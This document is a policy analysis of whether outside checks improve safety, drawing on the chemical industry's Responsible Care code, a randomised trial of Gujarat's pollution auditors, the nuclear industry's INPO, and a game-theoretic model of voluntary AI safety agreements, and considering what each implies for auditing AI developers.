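There is little evidence on whether checking AI companies makes their models safer, partly because people disagree about how to measure safety. Pollution is easier to measure, so researchers have tested whether industrial companies behaved better after making a promise or being audited. The evidence from the nuclear power industry is less rigorous, but its system of checks has lasted more than four decades.

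### Responsible Care, a code without sanctions

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at some companies also hurt the reputations of careful ones.

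Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, it required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check their progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but in the code's first decade it never expelled one for breaking the code.

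King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants above a certain size must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

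King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same industry, because large plants usually emit more than small ones.

Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the code began, and the study found no sign that the code helped them improve faster. They improved more slowly in the main estimates, but this is only weak evidence of harm, because the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies.

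The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. In the company-level estimates, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. Without the comparison with non-members, the association could have presented the industry-wide fall as a success for its code.

King and Lenox suggest that membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer easily tell them from careful companies. But companies chose whether to join, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately. The study also didn't measure accidents. Other researchers examined accidents from 1988 to 2001 and concluded that Responsible Care had made them less likely at members' plants.

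From 2005, members had to get certification from an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

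These studies suggest that adding an outside checker to a weak code may achieve little, though they can't rule out a small benefit, especially in reducing accidents, which are rare. If certifiers mainly confirmed that a company followed the code's management practices, its plants could pass without polluting less. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that effective schemes have impartial checks and also discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. Certification added checks to Responsible Care but didn't necessarily add such pressure.

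The finding about membership probably applies to AI companies, which also share a reputation and could use a common pledge to look alike. The 2026 White House accord has the same weakness as the code, because it requires procedures but specifies much less about how safe the resulting models must be.

The study would be hard to repeat for AI. With only about ten frontier developers, one bad year at one company could decide whether signatories looked safer than the rest. AI also has no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory, since even California will publish only combined figures on incidents. A fair comparison would require every developer, whether or not it had signed a pledge, to publicly report the same kinds of incidents.

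A voluntary scheme could work better with few companies, though. King and Lenox cite Mancur Olson's argument that, in a small group, one or two members may gain so much from a common benefit that they will pay more than their share to secure it. A leading AI developer might accept expensive checks for this reason if an accident anywhere in the industry could cost it billions.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

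The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or $480 at the time, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors could not have been taking all the required samples at that price.

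Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different audit system. They randomly assigned 240 of 473 plants to keep the ordinary system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other 233 each had a randomly assigned auditor, whom the researchers paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of these auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

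| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Auditor's fee | About 24,000 rupees on average, from the plant | 45,000 rupees from a central fund, then 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance | About 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
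| Repeat readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings put 59% above it. Judging by the last two rows, which count readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, auditors seem to have invented figures that were low enough to pass without looking suspiciously good.

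The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed auditors' behavior, and that the trial hadn't simply attracted more honest firms.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower on average about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction was in water pollution.

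The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. In more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator responded with a closure warning or an order to cut off the plant's utilities. It did so in less than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than 50%.

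Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the readings might have begun to collude with auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

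Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. The Gujarat trial is good evidence that this arrangement can corrupt audits, but not that AI auditors will cheat as often. A large audit firm has a more valuable reputation to protect than a firm selling cheap pollution reports. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in markets with a few large firms, but argue that American experience shows reputation isn't enough without oversight.

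A state could assign AI auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. The assignments would have to last several years, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. A developer would also have to show its secrets to a firm it hadn't chosen, which would worsen one of the main drawbacks of accepting verification.

Repeating an audit of an AI company would be harder than repeating a pollution reading. In Gujarat, half of the repeat visits took place within about ten days. An AI company might change its model in that time, so it would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested, with the same safeguards and settings. Some conclusions, such as whether a safety argument is convincing, depend on judgement rather than on a measurement that can be repeated.

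Repeating only some audits would also work less well for AI because there are so few AI companies. If each of an auditor's reports has a 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has about an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked, but an auditor with a single AI client has only a 20% chance. Repeating a sample of the tests and record checks within every AI audit would therefore work better.

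### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

American electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They expected another accident at any plant to threaten the whole industry. INPO inspects and grades their plants, in addition to the inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

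The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. Those borrowed for a single inspection could not come from the company being inspected. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant.

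INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which indicated problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president read them privately to the chief executives of all 26 companies. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain the grade to the others immediately. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4.

The companies insured their plants through a mutual insurer, which could also see the grades and charged less for well-rated sites. No company had left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight and would probably have risked losing its cover.

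INPO could also draw on the regulator's power. From 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox quote a description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and consider its power to punish companies an important difference between INPO and Responsible Care.

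Safety improved after INPO began its work. According to the National Commission, automatic emergency shutdowns became much less common, and the industry's collective radiation accident rate fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can tell how much, because every nuclear operator joined, which left no comparison group, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants.

Operators also had a commercial reason to accept INPO's inspections. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT analysis that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive said recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown cost roughly $10 million. An AI developer may gain much less from finding a dangerous ability in its model, because fixing the problem could delay a profitable release.

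New reactor companies are less willing to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to rules developed for larger reactors. New companies haven't seen the benefits that established operators have, and may regard INPO as more red tape.

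Their reluctance matters more because the NRC plans to reduce its own inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh once worked at INPO on loan from a nuclear company, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, so he is well informed about it but not entirely independent. If the NRC inspects less because it relies on INPO, companies outside INPO could escape much of the scrutiny.

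The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) includes an account by INPO, which says its authority comes from the companies' chief executives. When companies have broken its rules, INPO has responded with conversations between chief executives, approaches to the company's board, or a summons before INPO's board. It also gives the NRC some of the performance data it collects.

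AI developers could copy the private grading. A chief executive might discuss a failed safety test more frankly with a dozen peers than in public, and the peers would understand the technical excuses. But the public would learn little and could not use the grades to check whether a particular company had kept its promises.

Using peer inspectors is a bigger problem. Regulation limited competition between electricity companies, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran their plants. AI developers compete directly, so peer inspections would expose their secrets to rivals. Elon Musk's proposal that they test one another's models would do the same. The Oil & Gas Journal raised similar objections when the National Commission considered INPO as a model for oil companies, and added that cooperation between competing companies could break antitrust law. Independent inspectors would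 avoid much of this problem, but qualified ones are scarce.

An AI version of INPO would also need a strong regulator behind it. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but no American agency has the routine authority to license and shut down AI models that the NRC has over nuclear plants. Even INPO took almost a decade to prove its influence at Peach Bottom, and AI companies may release several generations of models in that time.

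The National Commission concluded that self-policing should supplement government regulation, not replace it. It cited the American Petroleum Institute as a warning, because the institute both wrote safety standards and lobbied for oil companies. Industry officials said the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning rules almost every company could already meet. The AI standards body that developers have discussed could fail in the same way, especially if it also lobbied for developers.

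### A model of voluntary promises in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, by The Anh Han and three co-authors, uses game theory to model when AI developers would make and keep safety agreements. Two developers compete for a large prize, B. In each round, a careful developer pays a safety cost, c, and moves at speed 1. A careless one avoids that cost and moves at a faster speed, s, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. They also share a smaller market benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds.

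If a careful developer needs W rounds to finish, the average payoffs per round are:

- both careful: B/(2W) + b/2 − c each
- careful against careless: b/(s + 1) − c for the careful developer
- careless against careful: (1 − p) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) for the careless developer
- both careless: (1 − p) × (sB/(2W) + b/2) each

Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds, a market benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1 and a careless speed of 1.5. These values give the following payoffs.

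| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against careful | Careful against careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

At a 60% chance of disaster, a developer does better by being careless whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 61 instead of 51 against a careful rival, and 30.8 instead of 0.6 against a careless one. Both therefore end up with 30.8, although they would have had 51 each if both had been careful. This conflict between individual and joint interests arises when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, the two developers together gain more by being careless. Above it, developers tend to be careful without outside intervention.

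A blanket rule that slows down every careless developer can solve the problem when the risk is 60%, but when the risk is 20%, the same rule can lower developers' payoff from 61.6 towards 51. A regulator could avoid this by applying the rule only to risky technologies, but it may not know which ones are risky until people are already using them.

In a model by Han and colleagues, two developers choose whether to enter a safety agreement, which takes effect only if both accept. If one accepts and then cheats, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A rival that does this also loses some speed. A developer that refuses the agreement can be careless without punishment. In simulations, developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

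In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful strategy was to keep the agreement, punish anyone who broke it, and be careless with anyone who refused to sign. The table shows why. At 60%, refusing gives a payoff of 30.8, while signing and complying gives 51, minus a small deduction for making the agreement. At 20%, refusing gives 61.6, so developers stay out and keep taking risks.

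Voluntary agreements therefore did better than blanket punishment in two situations. When punishment was effective and punishers lost little by using it, the agreements avoided suppressing useful risk-taking where danger was low. When punishers lost a lot by punishing a cheat, the agreements reduced carelessness in much of the range where blanket punishment had left it common. But in this second situation, some cheats also survived by signing agreements and breaking them. Responsible Care had much the same weakness, since companies could join, do little and keep their membership.

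The case for leaving low-risk developers alone is weaker than it looks, because the model counts only the developers' gains and losses. In the model, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's winnings but harms no one else. In the 20% example, carelessness gains each developer 10.6 units per round. If each developer's disaster also did the public more than 53 units of harm per round, or about 3,500 over the 67 rounds a careless developer needs to finish, the expected harm would exceed that gain, and society would be better off with careful developers.

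Developers in the model also interact in pairs, so each can respond differently to each rival. A real developer uses the same frontier model to compete with several companies, so it can't be careful towards those that signed an agreement but careless towards one that refused. A single refusal could therefore give every signatory a reason to leave. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more players, but leave agreements among many developers to future work.

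Most importantly for verification, the developers in the model always find out when a rival has cheated, which AI companies usually can't do. If they caught only one breach in four, the average punishment per breach would be a quarter as strong, and signing an agreement and then breaking it would become more attractive.
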